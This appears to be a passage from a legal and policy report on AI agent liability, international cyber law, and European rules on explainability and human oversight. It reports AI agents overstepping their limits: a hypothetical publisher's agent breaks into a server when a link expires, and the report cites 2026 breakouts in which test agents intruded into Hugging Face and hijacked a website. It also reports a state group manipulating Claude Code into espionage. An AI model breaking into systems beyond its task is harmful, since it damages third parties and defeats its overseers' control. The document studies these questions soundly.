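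The host must also decide whom to sue. The developer knew the most about the agent's failings but did not know about the expired link. The publisher knew about the task but may not have known about the failings. Each can blame the other, and both can blame the host for not fixing the flaw. If a court assigned 50% of the fault to the developer, 30% to the publisher and 20% to the host, the host's claim would fall from $200,000 to $160,000.

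### Why the photographers probably get nothing

In October 2015 a gas storage site outside Los Angeles began to leak, releasing up to 55 tons an hour. About 15,000 people moved out of the area for months. Local businesses, including a martial arts school and a day care centre, lost their customers and sued the gas company for negligence.

The plaintiffs in *Southern California Gas Leak Cases* lost. Cuéllar (2019) wrote for California's Supreme Court that people generally have no duty to avoid carelessly causing "purely economic losses", meaning lost money that does not arise from injury to a person or physical damage to property. The main exception is a "special relationship", in which the defendant badly carried out a transaction meant to benefit the victim. For example, a restaurant could recover income it lost because a contractor renovated its premises late, even though the landlord had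 hired the contractor.

The photographers have no such relationship with the publisher or the developer. They could sue the host, with which they have a contract, but hosting contracts often limit what the host must pay. A negligence claim against the host is also unlikely to help them. After hackers forced Colonial Pipeline to shut its fuel pipeline in 2021, a petrol station sued the company on behalf of more than 11,000 others. A federal judge in Georgia dismissed the case because Colonial owed the station no duty, according to Law360's *EZ Mart 1, LLC v. Colonial Pipeline Company*.

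*Class Action Looks to Represent Gas Stations* reported that that station's sales had fallen by nearly $8,000 in a month. If the other stations' sales had fallen by the same amount, the total would have been about $88 million, 20 times the $4.4 million ransom that Bloomberg Law's *Colonial Pipeline Beats Gas Station's Ransomware Shutdown Claims* (2022) says Colonial paid. When an attack stops a service that many businesses use, most of the loss can fall on people who have no legal claim.

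Even the host's claim is uncertain, because corrupting a database may not count as "physical injury to property". The host can argue that the contents of its disks have changed, but the publisher can reply that the disks work as well as before.

The court's reason for the rule was that if the martial arts school could sue, perhaps its suppliers could too, and their suppliers, with no obvious place to stop. The trial judge in the gas case had taken the opposite view, reasoning that companies which don't face the full cost of their accidents "will underinvest in precautions". A compromise may be possible for software, because the host has a list of its photographers, whereas nobody had a list of everyone who did business near the gas leak. A legislature could let direct customers of a hacked service recover lost income, up to a limit, and exclude everyone further down the chain.

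### Software as a product in Europe

From 9 December 2026, European Union law will treat software much like physical products. *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), usually called the Product Liability Directive, replaces a law from 1985. Legal 500's *Your Software Is About To Become A “Product”* (2026) explains that the directive covers AI systems and cloud services and treats providers of AI systems as manufacturers. Victims must show that a defect in the product caused them harm of a kind the law covers, but they don't have to prove carelessness.

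This removes much of the argument about whether the harm was foreseeable. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that a person is entitled to expect, so an agent that breaks into servers to get around an expired link is plausibly defective. Courts can order a developer to disclose evidence. If the developer refuses, the court can presume that the product was defective, so a victim may win without explaining how the model works.

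But only natural persons can claim under the directive, so the host can't. According to the European Parliament's summary, the directive covers the destruction or corruption of data only if people don't use the data for professional purposes. Many of the photographers are natural persons, but they use their pictures professionally, and the directive doesn't cover a week's lost income. That leaves the couples, who account for $100,000 of the $1.3 million. They would claim against the agent's developer, because a business that only uses a product isn't its manufacturer. They might also claim against the host, because a hacker's use of a vulnerability doesn't reduce the software maker's liability.

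The directive will also take effect unevenly. It applies only to products that reach the market from about that date, although a substantial update can bring an older product under the new rules, according to Jones Day's *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive*. Frontier developers update their agents often, so many older agents may soon be covered. Each member state must also write the directive into its own law. By June 2026 only Hungary had done so, and on 4 December Matheson's *The New EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) reported that Ireland hadn't published a draft.

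The EU had planned a second law for cases like the host's. The AI Liability Directive, proposed in 2022, would have made it easier to prove fault and causation in ordinary negligence claims. The Commission formally withdrew it in the second half of 2025, during what *The EU's Approach To AI Liability* (Micallef Grimaud, 2026) describes as soul-searching about over-regulation. Businesses must therefore rely on each country's own law. The proposal would have helped the host more than the photographers, because it let each country decide which losses count.

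### The English position

The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a group of legal experts whose statements are influential but don't bind courts, consulted in January 2026 on a draft legal statement about AI harms that nobody caused deliberately. The taskforce concluded that English law can already handle most of them. SCL's *UKJT says English law already has the tools to address AI harms* summarises the taskforce's view that AI has no legal personality and cannot owe duties. An employer must pay for wrongs that its staff commit at work, even if the employer did nothing wrong. It isn't liable in the same way for an AI agent, because an agent that owes no duties can't commit a legal wrong.

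The publisher could still be liable for an employee's negligence if the employee used the agent carelessly, as Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *UK Jurisdiction Taskforce consults on draft legal statement on liability* notes. But an employee who gave a sensible instruction to a well-reviewed agent may not have been negligent.

English product liability won't help the couples for now. The taskforce considers that it typically covers AI only when the AI is part of a tangible product, which would include a robot vacuum cleaner but not the publisher's agent. In October 2026 the Law Commission, which advises the government on legal reform, proposed extending product liability to software and AI. The Commission expects to report in late 2027, after which the government will decide whether to legislate.

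### What these gaps do to incentives

Suppose the publisher's agent has a 1% chance each year of causing the $1.3 million incident. The expected harm is $13,000 a year, so somebody ought to buy monitoring software if it would prevent the incident for $5,000 a year. But if the publisher would have to pay only the host's $200,000, its expected liability is $2,000 a year, and it saves money by not buying the software.

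Frontier developers would face a similar problem even if courts held them liable for every loss, because no company can pay more than it has. Suppose a developer has $10 billion in assets and a 1-in-1,000 chance each year of causing $500 billion of damage. The expected harm is $500 million a year, but the developer can lose only its $10 billion, so its expected liability is $10 million a year. A safeguard that halved the risk would reduce expected harm by $250 million a year, but if it cost $20 million a year, the developer would spend four times the $5 million it saved in expected liability.

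These figures overstate the expected liability because they assume that victims always find the culprit. Two of the organisations that Anthropic's models entered had not noticed the intrusions. If victims traced only half of all intrusions, the expected liability would halve again. Developers have other reasons to be careful, such as protecting their reputation and staying in business, but the threat of damages adds little when the possible harm is 50 times what the company owns.

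### Proposed repairs

Strict liability would make the publisher or the developer pay without proof of carelessness. This would help the host and end the argument about what the publisher or developer could foresee. It would not help the photographers unless the legislature also changed the rule on financial loss, and it would not solve the problem of harm that exceeds a company's assets.

Gabriel Weil, an American law professor, has proposed that courts award extra, punitive damages for near misses, which are small incidents that could easily have been catastrophes. If the developer in the example took its 1-in-1,000 risk and caused a $200,000 incident, a court could order it to pay $500 million, the whole expected harm. The company could afford that, but not the damages for the catastrophe itself.

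Punitive damages based on the risk of a disaster would be hard to impose. A court would need to estimate that risk, and nobody can say whether it was 1 in 1,000, which would put the damages at $500 million, or 1 in a million, which would put them at $500,000. The US Supreme Court has also said that punitive damages should rarely exceed nine times the compensation, and $500 million is 2,500 times the $200,000 in compensation. A legislature might avoid that limit with a civil fine. Either penalty would give companies a strong reason to hide the near misses that regulators most need to hear about.

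Compulsory insurance would raise the amount available to victims. If the developer had to carry $50 billion of cover, a fair premium would be about $50 million a year, and halving the risk would cut the premium by about $25 million. The $20 million safeguard would now be worth buying. An equally effective $100 million safeguard still wouldn't be, though society would gain from it. This assumes that insurers can price the risk. They normally use past claims to do that, and there are hardly any. Current policies may not cover this kind of harm well either. Vorys, an American law firm, advises companies to check their cyber, professional and directors' insurance for gaps.

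*Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) describes a precedent from nuclear power, a 1957 American law that caps the industry's liability for a radiological accident at the maximum insurance available. Victims can count on quick payment, but the harm can exceed the cap. Kierans and colleagues think a similar cap, offered as a reward, could persuade AI companies to adopt rigorous safety standards. The public would have to gain a lot in return, because the cap would write into law the gap between harm and liability that insurance is supposed to narrow. A cap makes sense only if inspectors can verify that the standards are strict and that companies follow them.

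Voluntary standards can affect liability without any new law. American courts judge negligence by what is reasonable, and Kierans and colleagues argue that this gives legal weight to documents such as the AI Risk Management Framework from NIST, the US standards agency. A company can't excuse itself by showing that its competitors are equally careless. In 1932, a court found a tugboat operator at fault for having no working radio receiver, although most tugs had none, because a radio cost little compared with the cargo it could have saved.

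A judge could reason the same way about the publisher's $5,000 monitoring software. Standards therefore help the host, which would otherwise have to persuade a jury from scratch that an agent needs limits on the servers it can reach. But a standard is only evidence of what careful companies do. It can't create a duty to the photographers, and one that the industry writes for itself may be lax. If it is, a court can follow the tugboat case and find that the whole industry has been careless.

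### Binding the AI itself

All these repairs make a person or company pay. Another idea is to make the AI itself a legal person that can owe duties and pay damages. *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?* (Alexander, Simon and Pinard, 2025) explains that legal systems distinguish subjects, which hold rights and duties, from objects, which do not. Courts and legislatures have treated AI as an object wherever they have ruled on the matter, so courts look for a person or company behind any harm it does.

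Alexander and colleagues think that treating AI as a legal object works less well as AI becomes more autonomous, and that judges may end up with convoluted and conflicting rulings. They accept that today's liability cases may be manageable this way, and are mainly concerned about later, more humanlike systems. They also separate two kinds of personhood that people often confuse. Corporations are persons because the law created them to manage dealings between people, whereas human beings are persons by nature and the law only recognises this.

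Only the corporate kind of legal personhood would help the host. If the agent were a legal person with its own money, the host could sue it without working out whether the publisher or the developer was at fault. The publisher might also have to pay for the agent's wrongs, as an employer pays for an employee's, which would close the gap in English law. But a legislature can make users pay for their agents' intrusions without making the agent a legal person.

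Personhood could also leave victims worse off. If the publisher's agent owed the host $200,000 but had only $10,000 in its account, it would pay 5% of the debt, while the publisher and developer claimed that the debt wasn't theirs. A legislature could require each agent to hold more money or carry insurance, but then that requirement would protect the victims and personhood would add little. There is also little reason to expect a fine to deter a model that has no use for money.

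Law-following AI is a more promising idea. Cullen O'Keefe and other legal scholars propose that developers design agents to refuse seriously illegal acts, even when a user orders them, and that the law give agents duties without giving them rights. Had the publisher's agent stopped at the expired link and asked for a new one, the photographers would not have lost $1 million that they are unlikely to recover in court. The idea isn't far-fetched, since one of Anthropic's newer models stopped when it recognised that its target was a real system.

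No developer can yet guarantee that a model will always stop, and older models in the same tests carried on. The law's requirements are also often unclear. In March 2026 a district court thought Amazon was likely to succeed in its claim that Perplexity's shopping assistant broke the CFAA, but in August the Ninth Circuit thought Amazon was unlikely to succeed. An agent told to obey the CFAA would have needed to predict the outcome of the appeal. The CFAA also depends on a person's intent, which an agent doesn't legally have, so the agent's designers would have to give it a substitute test, such as whether an action would be a crime if a human employee did it knowingly.

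A narrower instruction avoids most of this. Developers could train agents never to bypass a password or exploit a flaw in a system without its owner's permission, and stop them from contacting servers the task doesn't require. Shopping assistants would still be a hard case, but the publisher's agent would not. If a legislature then made developers strictly liable to the owners of any system their agents broke into, the host would no longer have to prove what anyone intended or foresaw.

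## Does international law restrain cyber operations that break nothing physical?

When a publisher's AI agent breaks into a server, national courts can try to work out who pays. When a foreign government's armed forces do this, international law matters most. Government experts at the United Nations agreed in 2013 that existing international law applies to states' use of computers, and the General Assembly later confirmed this. How it applies is still in dispute, because the main rules were written when attacks came from armies and bombs.

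*International Humanitarian Law and Cyber Operations* (Biggio and Kastelic, 2026), a paper for the UN's disarmament research institute, counts 36 states that had published their views on the subject by the end of 2025. These statements matter because international law comes partly from what states do and what they accept as binding.

Suppose the armed forces of one country, Northland, hack another, Southland, in three separate operations. In the first, they open the gates of a dam and flood a town, killing 30 people. In the second, they shut down the network of Southland's largest bank for a week, though every machine still works afterwards. In the third, they alter thousands of birth, marriage and death records in the civil register, and nobody notices for a year.

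| Rule | Test | Dam | Bank | Register |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Use of force | Scale and effects like those of armed force | Yes | Disputed | Probably not |
| Armed attack | The gravest uses of force | Yes | Probably not | No |
| Intervention | Coercion over matters a state decides for itself | If meant to coerce | If meant to coerce | Disputed |
| Sovereignty | Enough harm on another state's territory, or interference with government functions | Yes, if this is a binding rule | Perhaps, if this is a binding rule | Yes, if this is a binding rule |
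| "Attack" in war | Violence against the adversary | Yes | Only if lost function counts | Only if data count as an object |

### The rules in peacetime

Article 2(4) of the UN Charter forbids states to threaten or use force against one another. "Force" here means armed force, and the Charter's drafters rejected a proposal to broaden the term. But the type of weapon doesn't matter. CCDCOE's *Use of force*, a legal guide from a NATO-backed cyber defence centre, explains that states mostly judge an operation by its effects. A hacked dam is an easy case, because the flood kills people whether a hacker or a bomb released it.

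Governments disagree about cases like the bank. Israel asks whether a state would expect physical damage, injury or death, though it leaves room to reconsider. Italy calls loss of function controversial but sees an argument for including it, because societies depend so heavily on computers that a state can cut off essential services without breaking anything. Ireland would include significant impairment of critical infrastructure. France would consider circumstances such as whether a military body was responsible and how far the operation intruded. Norway says that digital sabotage of a country's banking system may amount to force.

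Buchan (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Prohibition on the Use of Force*, accepts that disabling computers or altering data can be force if it is serious enough. But he would leave economic harm to other rules, because he thinks Article 2(4) exists to prevent violence. On that view, Southland's complaint should be about the disabled network, not the lost trade. The altered register looks even less like violence. All these positions are largely untested, because no state was known to have accused another of breaking Article 2(4) by a cyberattack, as Brazil observed in 2021.

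Article 51 of the UN Charter lets a state use force to defend itself against an "armed attack". Most governments that have addressed the point reserve this term for the gravest uses of force, although the United States has said that any unlawful force can justify self-defence. Southland could respond to the flood with missiles as well as hacking, if that was necessary and proportionate. It probably couldn't do so over the bank. France doubts that force with limited or reversible effects is an armed attack, and Finland says only that the collapse of a whole financial system merits further thought.

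Finland has good reason to be cautious, because the Charter was meant to stop armed conflict from escalating. A broader definition of armed attack would cover more digital harm, but it would also give more victims lawful grounds to respond with force.

A state may not coerce another, even without force, over matters that each state decides for itself, such as elections or economic policy. Shutting down the bank until Southland dropped a tariff would clearly breach this rule, but shutting it down out of malice is harder to call coercion. Secretly tampering with the register may not seem like coercion either, because nobody can give in to pressure they don't know about. But some lawyers think a state also coerces another by taking away its control over such a matter, a view that Britain's attorney general supported in 2022. On that view, secret tampering could count as coercion.

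Sovereignty, a state's authority over its own territory, would offer the broadest protection if everyone agreed it was a rule. Britain regards it as a principle that underlies other rules, so an operation is unlawful only if it breaks one of those rules. France and Ireland treat a violation of sovereignty as unlawful in itself. An Israeli official described this dispute in a speech reproduced on the Cyber Policy Portal, without taking a final position.

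The *Tallinn Manual 2.0* (2017), an influential but unofficial guide to the law of cyber operations, treats sovereignty as a rule that a state can break by causing enough harm on another state's territory or by interfering with functions that belong to government. Keeping a civil register is such a function, so the rule protects the register better than it protects the bank. The manual reports no agreement among its experts on how much loss of function is enough harm to break the rule when nothing needs repair.

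### What counts as an attack in war

If Northland and Southland are already at war, the law of armed conflict applies too. Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, a 1977 treaty, defines attacks as "acts of violence against the adversary". Before an attack, commanders must check that the target is military and take feasible steps to spare civilians. They must call off the attack if they expect civilian harm to be excessive compared with the military advantage.

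For an operation that isn't an attack, commanders have a vaguer duty to take "constant care" to spare civilians. Biggio and Kastelic are inconsistent about whether commanders must also aim only at military targets. They include this requirement when explaining the law, but omit it when applying the narrow reading to malware that wipes a data centre.

Lawyers have traditionally understood violence to mean violent results, such as death or damaged property. Of the 24 states that mention the term "attack" in their published positions, Biggio and Kastelic class six (Australia, Britain, the Czech Republic, Denmark, Israel and New Zealand) as restrictive, meaning that they broadly require physical harm. Israel argues that "attack" has always had this meaning, and that physical damage is a technical fact that doesn't depend on how the other side perceives its loss. Under this reading, cutting the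 power to a military airfield would still be an attack if the planners expected it to make an aircraft crash.

Another 12 states take a broader view, though they differ on the details. France considers it an attack if the targeted system stops providing its service, even temporarily and reversibly. Japan gives the example of disabling a medical institution, and Costa Rica includes ransomware that encrypts data. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) also counts an operation that disables its target as an attack. The remaining six states haven't explained their view or want more study.

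Under France's reading, Northland has to show that the bank is a military target and weigh the harm to its customers. Under Israel's, it has to do this only if it expects physical damage. France's broader reading fits the record of cyber operations better, because few have caused physical harm, while economic damage and lost services are much more common. Israel's narrower reading fits the older meaning of "attack" better.

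The altered register also raises the question of whether data are an "object". Civilian objects are legally protected, and damaging one can make an operation an attack. Only 11 states have addressed whether data qualify. Denmark and Israel say they do not, because an object has always meant something visible and tangible. Seven states disagree, including Austria, Colombia, Costa Rica, France and Germany, and two want further study.

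The ICRC accepts that the question is unresolved, but argues that excluding essential civilian data, such as medical, tax and bank records, would leave an important gap in protection. Costa Rica argues similarly that a digital society can't function without such records. The gap is narrower than it sounds, because Denmark and Israel still treat tampering with data as an attack if it would foreseeably cause physical harm. If Northland had altered blood groups in hospital files rather than dates of marriage, they might well agree with the other seven.

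One possible compromise is to protect only essential data, but someone would then have to decide when data stop being essential and lose their protection. Experts raised this practical difficulty at a November 2025 workshop, described in the Lieber Institute's *The Impact of AI-Enabled Capabilities on the Application of International Law* (2026).

If data counts as an object, military data can also become a lawful target. A commander who could gain a similar advantage by deleting files or by bombing the building may then have to delete the files, which could save lives.

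### When a state's agent exceeds its orders

Now suppose Northland's army told an AI agent only to copy the bank's records, but the agent shut down the network on its own initiative. Southland must show that the shutdown was Northland's act and that it broke a rule of international law.

According to *Autonomous Cyber Weapons as AI-Enabled Digital Harms* (2026), the first point, attributing conduct to a state, is easy. The Articles on State Responsibility, a 2001 text by the UN's International Law Commission that lawyers widely use, treat the conduct of any state organ as the state's own. An army is such an organ, so its actions count as the state's no matter what carried them out. Buchan adds that this holds even when an organ exceeds its authority.

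Legal writers disagree about whether a state is always responsible for what its autonomous systems do. Verfassungsblog (2024) discusses a proposal by the legal scholar Bérénice Boutin that would free a state of responsibility if a fully autonomous system exceeded its mandate, because the causal link to a human decision would be too weak. The article rejects the proposal, arguing that causation is irrelevant to state responsibility. Balsillie Papers' *Governing Machine-speed Cyber Defence* contends that attribution depends on identifiable human intent, which autonomous defences may lack. For a state's own army, the better guide is the rule that a state is responsible for the conduct of its organs, because the army chose to run the system and the rule does not require intent.

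Scholars disagree more about whether a state can break the ban on force by accident. Most who have addressed the point think the state must intend to use force, usually against the state it hit. Buchan disagrees, and would hold a state responsible for force that its AI system used by mistake if a reasonable state in its position would have expected that to happen.

His historical evidence is mixed. In 1999 American pilots with an outdated map bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade. China said this broke international law "whether deliberate or not", and Russia and Iraq called it a violation of the UN Charter, but none of the three cited Article 2(4).

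Buchan also relies on recent government statements about cyber operations, none of which makes intention a condition. Australia and New Zealand refer to effects that a state "intended or reasonably expected". This evidence is better but not conclusive. Governments may have left out intention only because they weren't thinking about accidents, and the Australian wording could be a way of measuring the effects of deliberate operations.

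Buchan's test would give governments a good reason to be careful. A state that released an agent without adequate testing could hardly claim that the agent's behavior was unforeseeable, so it would be responsible for almost anything the agent did. It would not be responsible for a freak outcome if it had tested the agent well.

Opinions differ on how much planners can foresee. The Australian Army Research Centre's *Autonomous Cyber Capabilities and International Law* holds that planners generally know the expected effects in advance. The experts at the Lieber Institute's workshop were less confident about malware that rewrites its own code. Buchan believed that software sent to copy data could not yet decide to shut down a network, a view that looks too cautious after the breakouts of 2026.

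Buchan is writing about force, so applying the other rules to a disobedient agent requires some inference. Many lawyers think a state can't coerce by accident, so the outage probably wouldn't be an unlawful intervention. A breach of sovereignty may not require intention, because the Articles on State Responsibility leave that question to each rule. If the outage was an accident and didn't amount to force, Southland's best argument would depend on the sovereignty rule, which Britain says doesn't exist.

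In wartime, launching an unpredictable AI agent may itself be unlawful. If data count as objects under the law of war, Biggio and Kastelic would classify malware that spreads uncontrollably through civilian and military files as an indiscriminate attack. The same reasoning should apply to an agent that chooses its own targets and can't tell civilian files from military ones.

### When the agent belongs to a company

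The agents that broke out in 2026 belonged to companies, and Just Security's *Governing AI Agents Globally* points out that international law generally doesn't bind companies directly. Under the Articles on State Responsibility, a company's conduct counts as a state's mainly if the state instructs, directs or controls it, if the company is using governmental powers the state gave it, or if the state later adopts the conduct as its own. Regulating or licensing a company is not enough. No published account suggests that the US government directed OpenAI's test, so the intrusion into Hugging Face was not an act of the United States.

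In November 2025, Anthropic reported that a group it believed to be sponsored by the Chinese state had manipulated the company's Claude Code tool into carrying out much of an espionage campaign. If China instructed the group to do this, the campaign is legally attributable to China, even though the model was American.

The older rules leave a gap for contractors. If Northland's army runs the agent, Northland is responsible for what the agent does, even when it exceeds its orders. But if Northland gives a private firm a lawful task and the firm's agent breaks into a bank to complete it, Northland is generally not responsible unless it effectively controlled the operation. Governments didn't write these rules with AI in mind, but applied to agents, they would give a state a reason to outsource its riskiest work.

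### The duty to stop harm from one's own territory

Even if the act isn't Northland's, Southland may be able to complain that Northland let it happen. In 1946 two British warships struck mines in Albanian waters. In the *Corfu Channel* case that followed, the International Court of Justice held that a state must not knowingly let others use its territory for acts contrary to other states' rights, a duty lawyers call due diligence.

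States disagree about whether due diligence is a binding duty in cyberspace. CCDCOE's *Due diligence* lists 12 states that say it is, including Australia, France, Germany and Japan, and the African Union agrees. Estonia argues that without such a duty, victims would be defenceless when they can't prove that a state was responsible. The UK, Canada, Israel and New Zealand have described it as a voluntary norm. The UK reasons that if states call the norm non-binding, there can't yet be enough state practice to make it law. Supporters can reply that the duty is older than the internet and needs no new state practice to apply there.

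Those who accept the duty interpret it modestly. It applies only if a state knows about the harmful activity or, on some accounts, should have known. The state must then take reasonable steps within its means, but it doesn't have to succeed or monitor everything on its networks. Denmark requires significant harm, not just inconvenience. The Czech Republic says the harm need not be physical and could include serious disruption of critical infrastructure.

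The hijacking of a German website in May 2026, which Reuters tied to OpenAI's agents, shows how hard it would be to invoke this duty. Germany accepts the duty, but it would have to show that the US government knew or should have known about the agents. If no law requires developers to report breakouts, their government is less likely to find out in time to act and has a better excuse for not acting. Some states also limit the duty to "internationally wrongful acts", which may not cover a company's agent if its conduct isn't attributable to any state.

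The Just Security article, by staff of the non-profit Partnership on AI, proposes a broader duty. It suggests that states arguably must take care when they allow people to develop or deploy AI agents on their territory, and must try to prevent harm abroad even if a malfunction causes it. The duty would then be useful before an agent escapes, but most governments have not gone that far.

If Northland breaks one of these rules, enforcement is not automatic. The International Court of Justice can hear a case only if both states have accepted its jurisdiction, and the Security Council is often deadlocked. Southland could take countermeasures, which means suspending some of its own obligations to Northland until the breach ends. France says that a failure of due diligence can justify countermeasures but never the use of force. Southland can use any of these remedies for the altered register only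 after someone notices the changes and traces them to Northland.

### Treaties that make hacking a crime

Two treaties cover purely digital harm much more clearly, but they do so by requiring states to punish people. The Council of Europe's Convention on Cybercrime, signed in Budapest in 2001, has about 80 parties. Each must make it a crime to enter a computer system intentionally and without right, to damage, delete or alter data, or to seriously hinder a system's operation, even if nothing physical breaks. Anyone who deliberately shut down the bank or altered the register would have committed an offence in any country that had implemented the treaty.

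The UN General Assembly adopted a second treaty, the Convention against Cybercrime, in December 2024. Its core offences are similar to those in the Budapest convention, and it could bring in countries that stayed out of the earlier treaty, such as China and Russia. It takes effect 90 days after the fortieth ratification.

Neither treaty forbids one government from hacking another. Southland could charge Northland's officers, but Northland is unlikely to hand them over. Both treaties define these offences as intentional human conduct, so they don't require states to punish anyone for a break-in that an AI agent carried out unprompted. Under the Budapest Convention, a company can be liable too, but only if a person committed the offence for its benefit.

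Both treaties would still help investigators after an AI breakout. One country can ask another to preserve computer data before a provider deletes it, and parties to the Budapest convention must keep a contact point open day and night. Investigators might learn from the preserved logs whether somebody ordered the intrusion, which would help a prosecutor prove intent and the victim's government trace the act to a state.

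## Can the law require AI to be explainable and supervised by people?

After an AI agent breaks into a computer, investigators want to know why it did so and why nobody stopped it. European law already requires developers to make some AI systems understandable, and requires the businesses that use them to have people supervise them. The law selects these systems mainly by their use, so it covers a program that sorts job applications but not most general-purpose agents.

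### What European law demands

Suppose a supermarket chain uses an AI system to sort 2,000 applications for 20 jobs. The EU's AI Act classes recruitment as a high-risk use, along with education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, also applies.

| Rule | Who must comply | What it requires | Start |
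|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 13 | The system's developer | Output that the supermarket can interpret, and instructions that state the system's accuracy and limits | December 2027 |
| AI Act, Article 14 | The system's developer | A design that lets people monitor, override and stop the system | December 2027 |
| AI Act, Article 26 | The supermarket | Competent supervisors, logs, and suspension if a risk appears | December 2027 |
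| AI Act, Article 86 | The supermarket | An explanation for applicants who ask for one | Probably December 2027 |
| GDPR, Article 22 | The supermarket | No decision with serious effects by a machine alone, with exceptions | Since 2018 |

The AI Act's rules for high-risk systems were due to start on 2 August 2026, but National Law Review reports that an amendment postponing them took effect on 27 July. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems like the supermarket's, and 2 August 2028 for AI inside products that already have their own safety rules. Most systems on the market before those dates will be exempt unless their developers significantly change the design.

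Under Article 14, a supervisor must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output correctly, overrule it and stop it. They must also stay aware of "automation bias", the tendency to rely too much on a machine's advice.

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people a right not to be subject to a solely automated decision that has legal or similarly serious effects. A company may still automate such a decision if a contract makes this necessary, a law permits it or the person explicitly consents. In contract and consent cases, the person can still demand that a human review the decision. The fine for a breach can reach €20 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

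The word "solely" lets companies avoid the rule by paying somebody to approve whatever the machine recommends. The EU's Court of Justice made this harder in 2023, when it ruled that a credit score from the German agency SCHUFA was itself an automated decision if lenders relied heavily on it.

These rules don't require the supermarket to know how a neural network works. Article 86 entitles a rejected applicant to "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role and the main elements of the decision. In 2025 the Court of Justice interpreted a similar right under the GDPR, after a mobile phone company in Austria refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit rating. The court held that the company has to explain which of the customer's data it used and how, and that a complicated formula is not enough. The company might do this by showing how different data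 would have changed the result.

The supermarket could produce an explanation of that kind by rerunning an application with one fact changed. If the system rejected an applicant in 90 of 100 runs, but in only 20 after somebody added a driving licence, she would know that not having one had counted against her. This works for one decision based on one form, but it is much harder for an agent that spent six hours on a task, because each step changed what the agent saw next.

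Article 14 wouldn't cover most such agents anyway. The publisher's agent that broke into a server to fetch wedding photographs was doing ordinary office work, which isn't on the high-risk list. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were in a test. Their developers have separate duties under the Act's rules for the most capable models, but those rules don't require each agent to have a human supervisor.

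### Rules that depend on foresight

Reed and colleagues examined how four regulatory systems cope with AI agents: the AI Act and the rules for online platforms, data protection and UK financial services. All four assume that a firm can foresee the risks of its work, that people make its decisions, and that it can explain those decisions afterwards.

An agent chooses how to carry out its task and may use other AI systems, so the firm can't list in advance what the agent might do. As in the publisher's case, the developer and the user also each know only part of the risk, and commercial secrecy discourages them from sharing what they know.

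Supervising an AI agent after the event has a different weakness, which is that one failure is a poor guide to the next. The agent may act differently the next time it gets the same task. By contrast, when a clerk misreads a confusing form, a regulator can find the cause and warn other firms, whose clerks will probably misread it too.

As with a duty to report near misses, firms also have a reason not to search thoroughly for problems in their AI systems. Reed and colleagues point out that if a bank discovers bias in its lending system, that one discovery could put it in breach of the AI Act, data protection law and financial regulation.

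Rules that demand a result are less vulnerable because they depend less on what the firm could foresee. The Dutch tax authority used an automated scoring system that marked thousands of benefit applicants from certain minorities as suspected fraudsters. The tax authority argued that no person had decided to discriminate. The Dutch data protection authority rejected that argument because the tax authority had chosen to use the system and was responsible for the results.

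Even these rules are less strict in practice, because regulators publish guidance and a firm that followed it may only have to correct the problem for the future. Reed and colleagues conclude that firms have a duty somewhere between reasonable care and an absolute obligation. The AI Act, by contrast, specifies procedures in so much detail that compliance can become box-ticking. One exception is a business's duty to suspend a high-risk system when it has reason to think there may be a risk, which Reed and colleagues regard as absolute.

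They propose three main changes:

- Regulators should reach the developers and other suppliers, either through the contracts that regulated firms sign or directly. The UK Treasury can already designate a supplier whose failure would threaten the financial system and place it under supervision.
- Where a rule demands reasonable care, an agent should perform at least as well as a person would in the same situation. Britain's law on self-driving vehicles uses a similar test, based on a careful and competent human driver.
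- Supervision should happen while the agent is working, with live access to its logs and authority to suspend it. Other AI systems would have to do most of this.

Microsoft funded the research. It sells AI and cloud computing, though, so the proposal to regulate suppliers hardly serves its interests.

The human standard has an advantage because a court can apply it without asking what anyone foresaw. A competent office worker doesn't break into a server when a link expires, so the publisher's agent would fail the test. But the standard doesn't account for volume. At an error rate of one in 1,000, a person who makes 50 decisions a day makes a mistake every 20 working days, while an agent that makes 5,000 decisions an hour makes five mistakes an hour. Legislators would need to limit total harm as well as the error rate.

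### Watching a machine that is usually right

Human supervision protects people from an AI system's mistakes only if the supervisor notices them. Dratsch and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, tested this with 27 radiologists. Each rated 50 mammograms with the help of suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system, some of which the researchers had deliberately made wrong. The least experienced radiologists gave the correct rating about 80% of the time when the suggestion was correct, and about 20% of the time when it was wrong. The most experienced did better when the suggestion was wrong, but their accuracy still fell from 82% to 46%.

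*Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) gave 80 students a simulated flying task. Half had an automated aid that was usually right, and half worked without one. Students without the aid responded correctly to 97% of the events that the aid missed, while those with it responded correctly to 59%. When the aid made a recommendation that the instruments contradicted, students followed it about 65% of the time.

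These were students in a laboratory, but the radiologists were professionals, and a 2010 review by Parasuraman and Manzey found automation bias in experts as well as novices. The review also concluded that training and instructions don't prevent it. This is a problem for Article 14, which relies on supervisors being aware of the bias.

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) pooled 106 experiments in *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* and found that, on average, a person and an AI system working together did worse than the better of the two alone. Combining them tended to help when the person was better at the task than the AI, and to hurt when the AI was better. A duty of human oversight will therefore do less for accuracy as AI systems improve, even if their remaining mistakes are serious.

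In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green reviews 41 such policies and argues that people mostly can't do what the policies ask of them. Worse, he argues, the policies make it easier for governments to adopt faulty systems, because officials can point to a person who is supposedly in charge. When something goes wrong, that person may also get the blame that belongs to whoever bought the system.

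Before a government agency used an algorithm, Green would require it to justify the choice and produce evidence that its form of oversight works. The public would have a chance to review both. The supermarket could cheaply test its own oversight by slipping 50 deliberately bad rejections into the pile and counting how many its recruiters overturned. If they caught only ten, the company should not tell applicants that a person checks every decision.

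Such a test goes out of date when the system changes, and an agent may change every few weeks. Requiring the test is still much better than requiring supervisors to remain aware of their own bias, because an inspector can check the result.

### How many seconds a reviewer has

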